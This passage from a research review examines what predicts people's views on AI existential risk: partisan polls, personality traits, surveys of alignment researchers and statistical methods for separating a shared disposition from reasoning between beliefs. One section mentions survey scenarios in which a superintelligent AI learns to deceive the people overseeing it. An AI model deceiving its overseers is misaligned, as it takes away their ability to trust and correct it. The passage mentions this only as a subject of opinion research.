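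The table compares these results with answers about policy and the pace of development. It includes an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and figures on data centres from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). For the Politico questions, the columns show Trump and Harris voters.

| Opinion | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
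|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten humanity's future | April 2025 | 53% | 60% | Eichen and colleagues |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | September 2026 | 61% | 72% | The Blaze |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 2026 | 68% | 75% | Pew Research Center |
| Government should regulate AI strictly | April 2025 | 54% | 66% | Eichen and colleagues |
| AI development should pause | September 2026 | 44% | 58% | The Blaze |
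| Opposes new data centres nearby | February–March 2026 | 38% | 57% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | About half | About three-quarters | Los Angeles Times |

Politics seems to affect what people want done about AI more than how dangerous they think it is. The partisan gaps are 7 to 11 points for expectations of harm and 12 to about 25 points for the other questions. In the Politico poll, 17% of both Harris and Trump voters thought AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity. The difference between the two groups came mostly from the next answer, "significant risk", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

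Competition with China is one reason two people who see the same danger might want different policies. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that many Americans, Trump voters in particular, want to keep a lead over other countries even though they recognise serious risks. But Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans, including most people in both parties, want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

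Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect on support for regulation after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. Politics may still matter, because ideology was one of the controls. For example, a liberal Democrat and a liberal Republican may agree about regulation because both are liberal.

Even without such controls, party could explain very little of why beliefs about AI go together. For two groups of equal size, the correlation between party and a yes-or-no answer is the gap divided by twice the answer's standard deviation. The 11-point gap on extinction gives a correlation of about 0.12, and the 14-point gap on a pause gives 0.14. If only party connected these two answers, their correlation would be 0.12 × 0.14, or less than 0.02. Yes-or-no answers don't capture differences of degree, but even doubling both correlations would raise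 the result to only about 0.07.

### Leaders' cues or a fixed disposition?

A lasting disposition with a constant effect on people's views of AI should produce a fairly constant gap between groups. Yet the gap in concern reversed in five years, though conservatives did not become much less sensitive to threats or liberals much more so. People changing parties cannot explain the whole reversal. Even if 5% of each party had switched sides, and every switcher shared their new party's view of AI, the gap would have moved by only about ten points, half the actual swing.

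A more likely explanation is that people take cues from politicians they trust. Few voters have time to study AI policy, but many know that Trump wants rapid development and that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning artificial superintelligence. Voters who follow politics closely and identify strongly with a side should respond most to these cues, which would explain why opinion moved at the ends of the political spectrum and not in the middle.

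Many people also hold their opinions about AI risk so loosely that a cue can change them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In the poll, 27% said humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Voters don't always follow political cues about AI, though. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, despite his push to deregulate the industry. In September, 44% of them still favoured a pause that he opposed. Either his cues were too weak or too recent to change most of these voters' minds, or their fear of AI has some other source.

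AI itself also changed. In 2021 the word might have suggested driverless cars, but by 2026 it could equally suggest chatbots, data centres and technology executives on good terms with the president. These associations could have made a liberal who has always distrusted large companies more worried about AI, without their hearing a politician mention it. In the one-factor model, the disposition would have stayed the same while its loading on concern about AI changed. This fits Kahan's theory, in which cultural outlook affects beliefs about a risk only after the risk has come to stand for one side or the other.

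An experiment could help separate these explanations by telling randomly chosen people that Trump supports a pause, telling others that Sanders does, and telling the rest nothing about either man. If cues matter most, Republicans' views should depend on which name they read. In a weaker test, Castelo and Ward gave 200 conservatives one of two arguments for AI in healthcare. One appealed to patriotism, tradition and purity, the other to fairness and care, and the two groups were almost equally supportive (6.23 and 6.26). Castelo and Ward note that the arguments might have worked better if they had come from a trusted conservative source.

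### Why politics may explain little among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers disagree about timelines, the difficulty of control and P(doom), yet almost none of them are conservatives. Political outlook can explain little of this disagreement because nearly all of them share a similar one, just as technology optimism can explain little of the disagreement among AI researchers. If political outlook varied only half as much among alignment researchers as among the public, its correlation with concern would fall from 0.12 to about 0.06, and it would explain less than half a percent of the variation in their concern.

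People who are not conservative can still have very different values. They include both libertarians who dislike all authority and socialists who want governments to run the AI companies. The technology students in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey leaned liberal, but their individualism scores varied about 80% as much as the public's. Such differences may matter most for policy, and how much alignment researchers value liberty helps predict whether they support a pause.

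Identity protection could also work through groups unrelated to political parties. A researcher whose friends and employer all think AI is likely to be catastrophic may face serious social or professional consequences for deciding that it is not. So may a researcher at a company that sells AI who decides that it is. Technical skill offers little protection from this pressure. In Kahan's research on climate change, the people with the best scientific and numerical skills were the most polarised, perhaps because they were better at finding reasons to believe what their group believed.

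O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found mixed evidence that professional interests shape technical people's views. Compared with the public, the students expected more benefit to society from driverless cars and the automation of work, which both offer large profits, but slightly less from AI that personalises news and advertising, which is also highly profitable. Since only about 12% of the students worked directly on AI, the comparison is weak evidence about people whose careers depend on a particular view of AI's dangers.

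## Which personality traits predict views on AI risk?

Personality has an advantage over party politics as an explanation for people's views of AI because it changes less. The partisan gap in concern reversed within five years, whereas adults' personality test scores stay fairly stable for most of their lives. Personality could also affect people's views on every crux. For example, an anxious person might expect powerful AI to arrive too soon, escape control and catch governments unprepared.

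Most studies use the Big Five, traits that psychologists found by factor analysis of how people describe themselves. The five are openness to experience (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperativeness) and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions). The Dark Triad consists of three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (cold manipulation of other people), psychopathy (callousness and impulsive thrill-seeking) and narcissism (self-importance). Moral foundations are values rather than traits of temperament, and questionnaires measure them by how much weight people give to concerns such as compassion, tradition and liberty when they judge right and wrong.

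### Personality and general attitudes to AI

Stein and colleagues built the ATTARI-12 scale, then used it to test whether personality predicts attitudes to AI. Their 298 participants were American online workers, about two-thirds of them men. Each completed a 44-item Big Five test and a Dark Triad test, and responded to five statements measuring conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to suspect that secret activities lie behind public events. The researchers expected open, extraverted and agreeable people to like AI more, and conscientious and neurotic people to like it less.

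The table shows each trait's correlation with a favourable attitude and its coefficient, in standard deviations, from a regression that also included age, gender and the other traits.

| Trait | Correlation | Coefficient in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 | 0.10 |
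| Machiavellianism | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Psychopathy | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Narcissism | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.22 | −0.22 |

In the full model, agreeableness and conspiracy mentality were the only traits with statistically significant coefficients, although openness came close. In a simpler model with just the Big Five, age and gender, agreeableness had a coefficient of 0.29 and was again the only significant Big Five trait.

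Stein and colleagues suggest that trust explains both results. Agreeable people tend to assume that the companies developing AI mean well, while conspiracy-minded people suspect them. If so, the two scales must measure largely different kinds of trust, because they correlated at only −0.15, and adding conspiracy mentality to the model barely changed the coefficient for agreeableness. Agreeable people also tend to be optimistic, so they may think more about AI's benefits even if they do not trust the people who build it.

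ATTARI-12 leaves out catastrophe, so an agreeable person could score high on it and still have a high P(doom).

### How much a small correlation explains

Agreeableness has a correlation of about 0.2 with attitudes toward AI, so it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in them. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who is more agreeable than average has a 56% chance of liking AI more than the average person does, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

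Agreeableness, like party, could explain very little of why two beliefs go together. If it correlated at 0.22 with each belief and nothing else connected them, the beliefs would correlate at only about 0.05. All the predictors in Stein and colleagues' full model explained 14% of the variation in attitudes, so even combined they would produce a correlation of only about 0.14 between two beliefs, which is below Field's threshold for a link.

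Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. A person's score on a short test depends partly on mood, misreading and luck, and a measure's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from such errors. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

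Suppose a trait has a true correlation of 0.3 with concern about AI, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The observed correlation would be 0.3 × √0.42, or about 0.19. The trait would seem to account for 4% of the variation in concern when it really accounts for 9%. Researchers would also need about 205 people, rather than the roughly 85 needed with perfect measures, to have an 80% chance of finding a significant correlation.

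Measurement error cannot explain the weak correlations in Stein and colleagues' study, because the measures were reliable. With reliabilities of 0.81 for agreeableness and 0.92 for attitudes toward AI, correcting for error raises the observed correlation between them only from 0.22 to about 0.25. Error matters more in studies that measure each trait with just two questions or ask for P(doom) only once.

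### Agreement with statements about doom

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked about more extreme views of AI in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. According to Hedrih's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026), they surveyed 402 US residents in June 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. A randomly chosen group first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes.

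In this study, "P(doom)" means agreement with strongly negative statements, such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", rather than a stated probability of extinction. Most participants disagreed with these statements. People who were more agreeable, less neurotic or less lonely tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably. So did people who had higher self-esteem, considered themselves sociable and socially competent, or had more "affinity for technology", meaning interest in and experience with new technical systems.

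The result for neuroticism could come partly from the wording. Someone who worries about most things may agree that they worry about AI even if they think a takeover has a 1% chance. A calmer person might put the chance at 20% and still disagree, because they rarely worry about anything.

Several of these findings may also be the same finding, because the traits overlap. In a study of more than 20,000 Estonian speakers, neuroticism and loneliness correlated at 0.6 or higher after correction for measurement error. If neuroticism correlated at −0.2 with favourable views of AI, loneliness would correlate with them at about 0.6 × −0.2, or −0.12, even if loneliness had no effect of its own on those views. Low self-esteem often goes with neuroticism too. People who feel bad about their own lives may have a more negative view of most things, including AI.

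### Which findings repeat?

Dolan (2026) reports in *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* that Magnus Liebherr, Raian Ali and colleagues compared 281 people in the United Kingdom with 281 Arab residents of Gulf countries. Participants rated how often they felt positive emotions, engagement, meaning and accomplishment when they thought about AI. Neurotic people had a less favourable view of AI's effect on their well-being in both samples. Agreeable people had a more favourable view in the British sample, as did extraverted and conscientious people in the Gulf sample.

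The researchers also measured locus of control, which is how far people believe that their own actions, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. People who felt in control of their lives saw AI more favourably in both samples. This belief might make them more confident that humans can control AI, but the researchers did not ask about that.

The full set of predictors accounted for 31% of the variation in the British sample and 47% in the Gulf sample, much more than in Stein and colleagues' study. But one predictor, how competent people felt at using AI, mattered about as much as personality and is hardly a disposition separate from AI. The outcome was also largely emotional, and a person prone to negative feelings will probably report fewer positive feelings about AI, just as they would about their job or their neighbours.

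*The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* reports yet another pattern among 253 Chinese medical students. Positive attitudes to AI correlated at 0.37 with openness, 0.19 with agreeableness and −0.21 with conscientiousness.

The table compares the five samples. A plus sign means people higher in the trait viewed AI more favourably, a minus sign means they viewed it less favourably, and a dash means the study reported no clear link.

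| Trait | US, 298 people | US, 402 people | UK, 281 people | Gulf, 281 people | China, 253 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | + | + | + | – | + |
| Neuroticism | – | minus | minus | minus | – |
| Openness | Weak + | – | – | – | + |
| Conscientiousness | – | – | – | + | minus |
| Extraversion | – | – | – | + | – |

Agreeableness is the most consistent predictor, with a link in four of the five samples and no sample showing the opposite. Stein and colleagues also cite a South Korean study in which agreeable people had more positive attitudes. Neuroticism is the next most consistent. Results conflict for both conscientiousness and extraversion. In the case of extraversion, earlier work by Schepman and Rodway found that introverts had more positive attitudes to AI.

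The Chinese students also completed a scale of negative attitudes toward AI, which correlated at −0.26 with neuroticism, 0.25 with openness and 0.33 with agreeableness. If a high score meant a milder view of AI, as in the Spanish study described earlier, then more neurotic students viewed AI more negatively, and this would be a fourth sample showing that link. If a high score meant a harsher view, then more neurotic students had fewer objections to AI, and more open students were both more hopeful about AI and more critical of it, perhaps because they find it easy to imagine a very different future.

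### Dark traits and deceptive machines

Few personality studies have covered the scenarios that worry alignment researchers. A survey of 325 people did, and it separated the risks of narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from those of AGI. Its AGI scenarios, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described a sufficiently intelligent AI learning to deceive the people overseeing it. Participants rated the scenarios' plausibility and estimated their probability.

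Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted how much risk people saw in narrow AI, even after the researchers controlled for the Big Five and the overlap among the dark traits. The Dark Triad was also related to views of the AGI scenarios among participants who said they knew something about machine learning.

If manipulative people find deceptive AI more plausible, they may be assuming that any intelligent agent would behave as they do. That could affect whether they expect AI systems to develop dangerous goals, but it would have no obvious effect on their timelines. Findings that apply to only part of a sample also often fail to replicate. In Stein and colleagues' study, Dark Triad traits barely improved predictions of general attitudes toward AI, though a person can enjoy using AI and still expect it to lie.

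### What effective altruists prioritise

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. In a 2018 survey of the movement, 1,602 members answered personality questions. These included a Big Five test, with two questions for each trait, and a measure of "need for cognition", or enjoyment of hard thinking.

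The researchers averaged the priority each person gave to dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, then subtracted the average priority they gave to global poverty and mental health. Personality had little to do with this difference. The clearest relationship was with perspective taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else. People who did this less gave more priority to the large-scale dangers. The relationship was weak, but it remained after the researchers controlled for age and sex and corrected for the number of tests. It also concerns how much priority people give these dangers, which can differ from how likely they think them. Someone may put AI first because few other people work on it, while thinking that catastrophe is unlikely.

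Need for cognition may explain less than it seems to about who takes AI risk seriously. One of the statements that measures it is "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me," but people can enjoy abstract thought without trusting its conclusions, as Hanson's views illustrate. The effective altruists also averaged 4.35 out of 5 on need for cognition, higher than samples of the British and American public, which left little variation in the trait to explain their disagreements.

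A member of the movement later reanalysed the same survey by comparing people who called a cause the top priority with people who would give it no resources. This took 55 tests, one for each pairing of 11 causes and five traits. Ten were significant at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance. But none is convincing on its own, because the smallest p-value was 0.009 and the simplest correction for 55 tests requires a value below 0.0009.

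The author had predicted that people who put AI safety first would be more open to experience, but the data did not support this. Even the significant differences might have come from something other than personality. For example, supporters of work on climate change were more conscientious than its opponents, but women were much more likely to support that work and also tend to score higher on conscientiousness. The comparison also left out most respondents, because it included only those who gave extreme answers. One of the survey's organisers had earlier used the full range of answers and found mostly no relationship between the Big Five and people's priorities.

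### The personalities of alignment researchers

The best evidence on people who work on AI risk is a 2024 survey by AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. It covered about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who worked on other problems. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that both groups scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. Only the effective altruists were more agreeable than average.

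In the 2018 survey, male effective altruists were less neurotic than other men of similar age, by about 0.4 standard deviations among those aged 21 to 30, which is evidence against the idea that anxious people are drawn to frightening subjects. The conflict with AE Studio's results may come from the choice of comparison group, because AE Studio's figures for the general population apparently came from a Brazilian sample. Age and sex also affect Big Five scores, and most of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed were men under 30.

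The respondents were also self-selected. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. People who volunteer to fill in a long questionnaire for a charitable donation are probably more conscientious than colleagues who ignored the post.

A more serious problem is that AE Studio did not survey any group of sceptics. Most of the effective altruists it surveyed considered AI risk at least a somewhat promising area to work on. The effective altruists were more agreeable and more conscientious than the alignment researchers, by about 0.3 standard deviations on each trait (calculated from the published test statistics and approximate group sizes). This means a randomly chosen effective altruist would be more agreeable than a randomly chosen alignment researcher about 59% of the time. These differences could easily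 come from the kind of work each group does. The survey also cannot test the conjecture that concerned forecasters are more open and sceptical ones more conscientious, because that requires giving both groups the same test.

Few people in either group liked taking risks, with under 15% scoring 4 or more out of 5 on a general scale of risk-taking. AE Studio suggests that risk aversion may help attract people to this work. To show that, it would have to compare them with people of the same age and education in other fields, who might be just as risk-averse.

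AE Studio also tested whether alignment researchers' personality and moral scores predict their answers to questions about alignment. It used a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The predictions were significantly better than chance. That is a low standard, since 60% accuracy would meet it on a question that divided 125 people evenly.

More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Their score for valuing liberty helped most in predicting this answer, but the ranking doesn't show whether those who valued liberty more were more or less likely to support these measures. People who value liberty might well oppose a pause if they expect governments to enforce it. The answer also measures views on policy rather than P(doom).

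Some of these patterns are probably due to chance. One score has to be the best predictor for each question, and people can often think of a reason for it afterwards. Self-control best predicted who saw promise in research on controlling AI, which might reflect a real link or just the coincidence that both terms contain the word "control". AE Studio also found that researchers who preferred smaller, earlier rewards to larger, later ones were more favourable to theoretical work on alignment, with a correlation of 0.19 and a p-value of 0.03. A researcher who ran 40 such tests on random numbers would expect at least one result that strong. AE Studio describes the project as exploratory and recommends that others repeat it.

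One of its findings counts against the idea that fear of AI comes from a gloomy temperament. About 18% of the alignment researchers, or some 22 people, were leading or helping to lead an organisation in the field, and they included a group of extreme optimists. The questions about optimism concerned life in general, not AI. An optimist may be more willing to found an organisation whatever its purpose, so the leaders' optimism need not reflect their estimates of the risk. Still, the optimists among them had chosen to spend their careers trying to prevent an AI catastrophe rather than trusting that the problem would solve itself.

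## How can a shared disposition be told apart from inference between beliefs?

Party and agreeableness could each add very little to the correlation between two beliefs about AI, so people may have inferred one belief from the other. A single correlation can't show whether they did or whether a shared disposition led them to both beliefs. But four beliefs have six correlations between them, and the two explanations predict different patterns among the six.

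### Patterns among four beliefs

Suppose one disposition influences people's beliefs about timelines, dangerous goals, control and society's response in one population, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. In another population, each belief supports the next. People who expect AI soon infer that its makers will not understand its goals, then that it will be hard to control, then that society will fail to cope. Neighbouring beliefs in this chain correlate at 0.6.

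| Pair of beliefs | One disposition | Chain of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and goals | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Goals and control | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Control and society | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Timelines and control | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Goals and society | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Timelines and society | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Four beliefs can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and for each division a researcher can multiply the two pairs' correlations. With one disposition, the products are 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42. All three must equal 0.168 because each contains all four loadings once. In the chain, the products are 0.36, 0.13 and 0.13.

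Statisticians call the difference between two such products a tetrad. According to *Model Evaluation in Generalized Structured Component Analysis Using Confirmatory Tetrad Analysis*, Glymour and colleagues used tetrads to search for models that fit a set of correlations, and Bollen and Ting later used them to test particular models.

Another test compares people who agree about one of the beliefs. In the chain, timelines affect views on control only by affecting views on goals. Among people with the same view of AI's goals, those who expect AI soon should therefore be no more worried about control than the rest. The partial correlation measures what is left of a correlation when a third belief is held fixed:

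partial correlation = (*r*₁₃ − *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃) ÷ √[(1 − *r*₁₂²) × (1 − *r*₂₃²)]

Here 1, 2 and 3 are beliefs about timelines, goals and control. If the beliefs form a chain, the numerator is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. If one disposition underlies all three, the partial correlation is 0.33, because a person's view of AI's goals is only a rough guide to their disposition.

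Inference between beliefs can also pass the test on products. Suppose people use their timelines to infer their views on goals, control and society, each independently of the others, and these views correlate with timelines at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The three products all equal 0.21, as they would with a hidden disposition, because timelines act as the common cause. Holding timelines fixed would distinguish the two explanations, since inference would then leave the other three beliefs uncorrelated.

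But the test on partial correlations depends on accurate measurement. If the question about goals in the chain has a reliability of 0.7, people who give the same answer can still hold somewhat different views. The partial correlation between timelines and control would then be about 0.14 instead of zero, which a researcher could mistake for a sign of a disposition. Neither test shows which way people reason, because the chain produces the same correlations if they start from a low opinion of society and reason back to timelines.

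Both tests also need large samples when beliefs are weakly linked. If neighbouring beliefs correlated at only 0.25, Field's threshold for a link, the products in the chain would be 0.063, 0.004 and 0.004. A survey of 111 people, the size of Field's, would fail to detect the difference between the first product and the other two more than half the time.

### Networks that look like a disposition

Beliefs can also influence each other in both directions. Expecting AI to be hard to control may make someone doubt that society will cope, and that doubt may make control look harder. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a "mutualism" model of intelligence, in which each mental ability grows partly on its own and partly because others grow. For example, language helps children reason, and reasoning helps them learn language.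 In this model, people's test scores are positively correlated even if the limits on their separate abilities are unrelated and no general intelligence exists.

If all the abilities influence one another equally, the model produces exactly the same correlations as one factor with equal loadings. The same can happen with beliefs about AI. Suppose four beliefs have separate, equally strong causes, and each rises by 0.15 points whenever one of the others rises by a point. Once the beliefs settle, all six correlations between them are 0.46. One disposition with a loading of 0.68 on each belief would give the same correlations, so no test on these correlations could distinguish the two explanations.

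*Network Psychometrics* (2016) calls the latent variable in such cases a "convenient fiction", which may still be useful for summarising data. For yes-or-no answers, *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) proves that three models can be statistically equivalent: a common cause, a network, and a model in which the answers jointly produce an outcome. In the third model, the answers are correlated because researchers hold the outcome fixed.

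Recruitment can have a similar effect. Suppose beliefs about timelines and control are unrelated, and half of all people give a worrying answer to each question. A quarter of people would then be worried about both and a quarter about neither. A researcher who recruited only from these two groups would find a perfect correlation. Some of the links between answers in the 2023 forecasting project may have come from this kind of recruitment.

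P(doom) is also a poor measure of a disposition. Van der Maas and colleagues contrast a set of thermometers, whose readings agree because temperature causes them all, with an economic index, which summarises many figures but causes none of them. Someone who calculates P(doom) by multiplying their answers to the cruxes has made an index, which will correlate with those answers even if they are otherwise unrelated to one another. In health research, *Exploring the causal and effect nature of EQ-5D dimensions* addresses a similar question by using tetrads to test whether answers about matters such as mobility reflect a person's quality of life or help to determine it.

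In the Causal Attitude Network model, developed by the psychologist Jonas Dalege and colleagues, an attitude is a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviour that influence one another. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017) tests the model with American election surveys of 18,795 people from 1980 to 2012. People more interested in politics had more tightly connected attitudes to presidential candidates. Tightly connected attitudes were more stable and had more influence on behaviour.

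If beliefs about AI worked the same way, one might expect experts to have the most tightly connected beliefs. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found something closer to the opposite when it compared AI experts with registered voters in the United States on 18 scenarios. Voters who thought misuse of AI was likely tended to expect political and economic harm too, and those who expected such harm tended to expect catastrophe. Experts treated the likelihoods of these risks as more independent. The correlations fit two explanations. Perhaps experts distinguish more carefully between the risks, while voters rely on a general feeling about AI. Or voters may reason that political and economic breakdown would lead to catastrophe.

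### Changing one belief and watching the others

*Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* suggests that fear and loathing might correlate because fearful people come to loathe what they fear, or because some hidden characteristic produces both feelings. Reducing people's fear and checking whether their loathing also fell would help to distinguish these explanations. An experiment on beliefs about AI risk could similarly change one belief in a randomly chosen group and measure whether their other beliefs changed too.

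The table shows how much people's beliefs should change, in standard deviations, if an experiment makes their timelines more worrying by one standard deviation. The mutual-influence row uses the network described above.

| Explanation | Timelines | Goals | Control | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable disposition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain of inference | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Mutual influence | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

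Changing people's opinion of society instead would leave earlier beliefs unchanged if the beliefs form a chain, but would shift all the other beliefs if they form a network. Experiments can therefore distinguish explanations that produce identical correlations.

Researchers could also try to change the disposition, perhaps with a course that makes people more willing to trust long arguments. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, prove that a treatment that works only through a factor must change each answer in proportion to that answer's loading on the factor. If the course raised the disposition by half a standard deviation, answers with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 should rise by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. If only one answer changed, the course must have affected it through something other than the disposition.

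Their rule also covers differences between groups. If expertise were related to the answers in Bates's survey only through a general disposition, answers on the five steps where experts and non-experts did not differ substantially would have to depend very little on that disposition. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the rule to data on a life-satisfaction scale and later deaths. They found strong evidence that a single underlying "life satisfaction" did not account for how the answers related to mortality, so a scale can appear to have one factor even when that factor does not account for the causal relationships.

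### Do people carry a change of mind over to other beliefs?

Political scientists use "static constraint" to mean that views go together across people, and "dynamic constraint" to mean that changing one view changes another. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, looked for dynamic constraint in experiments on members of the public and political elites. Even people whose views went together could change one without changing related ones. The article's *Errata* correct nine misstatements, but this conclusion stands because the average effect on related views is still small and indistinguishable from zero.

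In an earlier pair of experiments, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018, *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*) gave people one of five newspaper opinion pieces. Reading a piece moved people's views on its issue by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. Their views on other issues hardly changed.

These results suggest that views can go together without much active inference between them, but small effects are hard to detect. Suppose an article shifts readers' views on its own issue by 0.5 points, and a quarter of that change carries over to their views on another issue. The second shift would be only 0.125 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small.

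People may also fail to see what a new fact implies. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* calls this explanation "cognitive intractability". *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* describes an experiment with 2,414 Americans that tested whether pointing out connections helps. Participants received facts about income inequality and social mobility, with or without cues about other issues. A similar cue about AI might be one sentence explaining that if AI arrives sooner, there is less time to solve the technical problems.

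*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiments on AI. The three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK, tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

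In the first experiment, the existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the effects were 0.25 and 0.12 points, but the effect on immediate harms was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they tested. On a ten-point scale in the same experiment, neither effect was significant after this adjustment. The headlines had no consistent effect on how likely or serious people thought immediate harms were.

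The results give little support to the idea of distraction, but they are weak evidence about why beliefs go together. People might have inferred that an AI able to threaten humanity could also spread misinformation. Or frightening headlines could equally have made AI feel worse in general, raising both ratings without any inference. The wording was also a problem, because participants rated how likely AI was to cause or "be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact, and added separate questions about each. None of their main outcomes was about timelines, control or society's response.

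In their factor analysis, existential and immediate risks loaded on different factors. This helps with a question the attitude scales left open, because it shows that concern about extinction is more than a strong version of concern about bias or jobs. The two factors could still correlate, so a shared disposition could still affect both kinds of concern.

The Harvard event exposed people to arguments for longer but provides weaker evidence about cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, which had no comparison group. Attendees might have given higher estimates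 after the event because they had just heard a persuasive speaker, or because they knew which answer the event favoured.

P(doom) in the survey meant the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates after the talk, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the talk, familiarity with the subject did not correlate significantly with people's estimates, but afterwards the correlation was −0.25. Familiarity therefore could not have been an important common cause of worried answers in this audience before the talk.

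The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. Higher estimates of the risk might have caused this, but attendees had also just heard a case for both a higher estimate and a higher priority. The study relates changes in estimates to changes in confidence, not to changes in priority. Attendees did not give their timelines or rate how hard AI would be to control, so the study can't show whether changing their view of one crux changed their view of another.

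### Where opponents' arguments diverge

Another way to look for inference is to examine the reasons people give. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and critics. They divided each argument into premises and compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. They then used the models to judge whether each disagreement between two premises stood on its own, which they call a "root", or would disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement.

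The table compares each type of premise's average share of the two sides' arguments with its average share of the root disagreements.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the rest. Causal claims and forecasts produced about two-thirds of the root disagreements, while value judgements made up a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises. If a disposition separates these speakers, it probably affects how they expect the world to work, not just how bad they think extinction would be. Caution that changes people's choices but not their beliefs would be a poor explanation.

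The comparison also provides evidence of inference between beliefs. The models found 19,499 disagreements about existential risk, of which 12,761 were roots. The other 35% or so would have disappeared if the speakers had settled another disagreement. For instance, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy had seven disagreements, and four of them followed from whether AI's abilities would grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The share that depended on another disagreement was lower for arguments about jobs (about 25%) and human relationships (19%).

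Even so, pairs of arguments with any disagreement contained 1.7 roots on average. A disposition could explain why opponents differ on several independent points, but so could the way the researchers paired the arguments. Every pair has one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion, and people naturally give premises that support their conclusions.

Koçak and colleagues stress that they studied expressed arguments, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. Someone who dislikes AI for another reason could learn a good argument about control and repeat it on a podcast. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning without reservation, but that check did not cover the models' judgements about which disagreements would disappear.

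### Repeated surveys and sudden news

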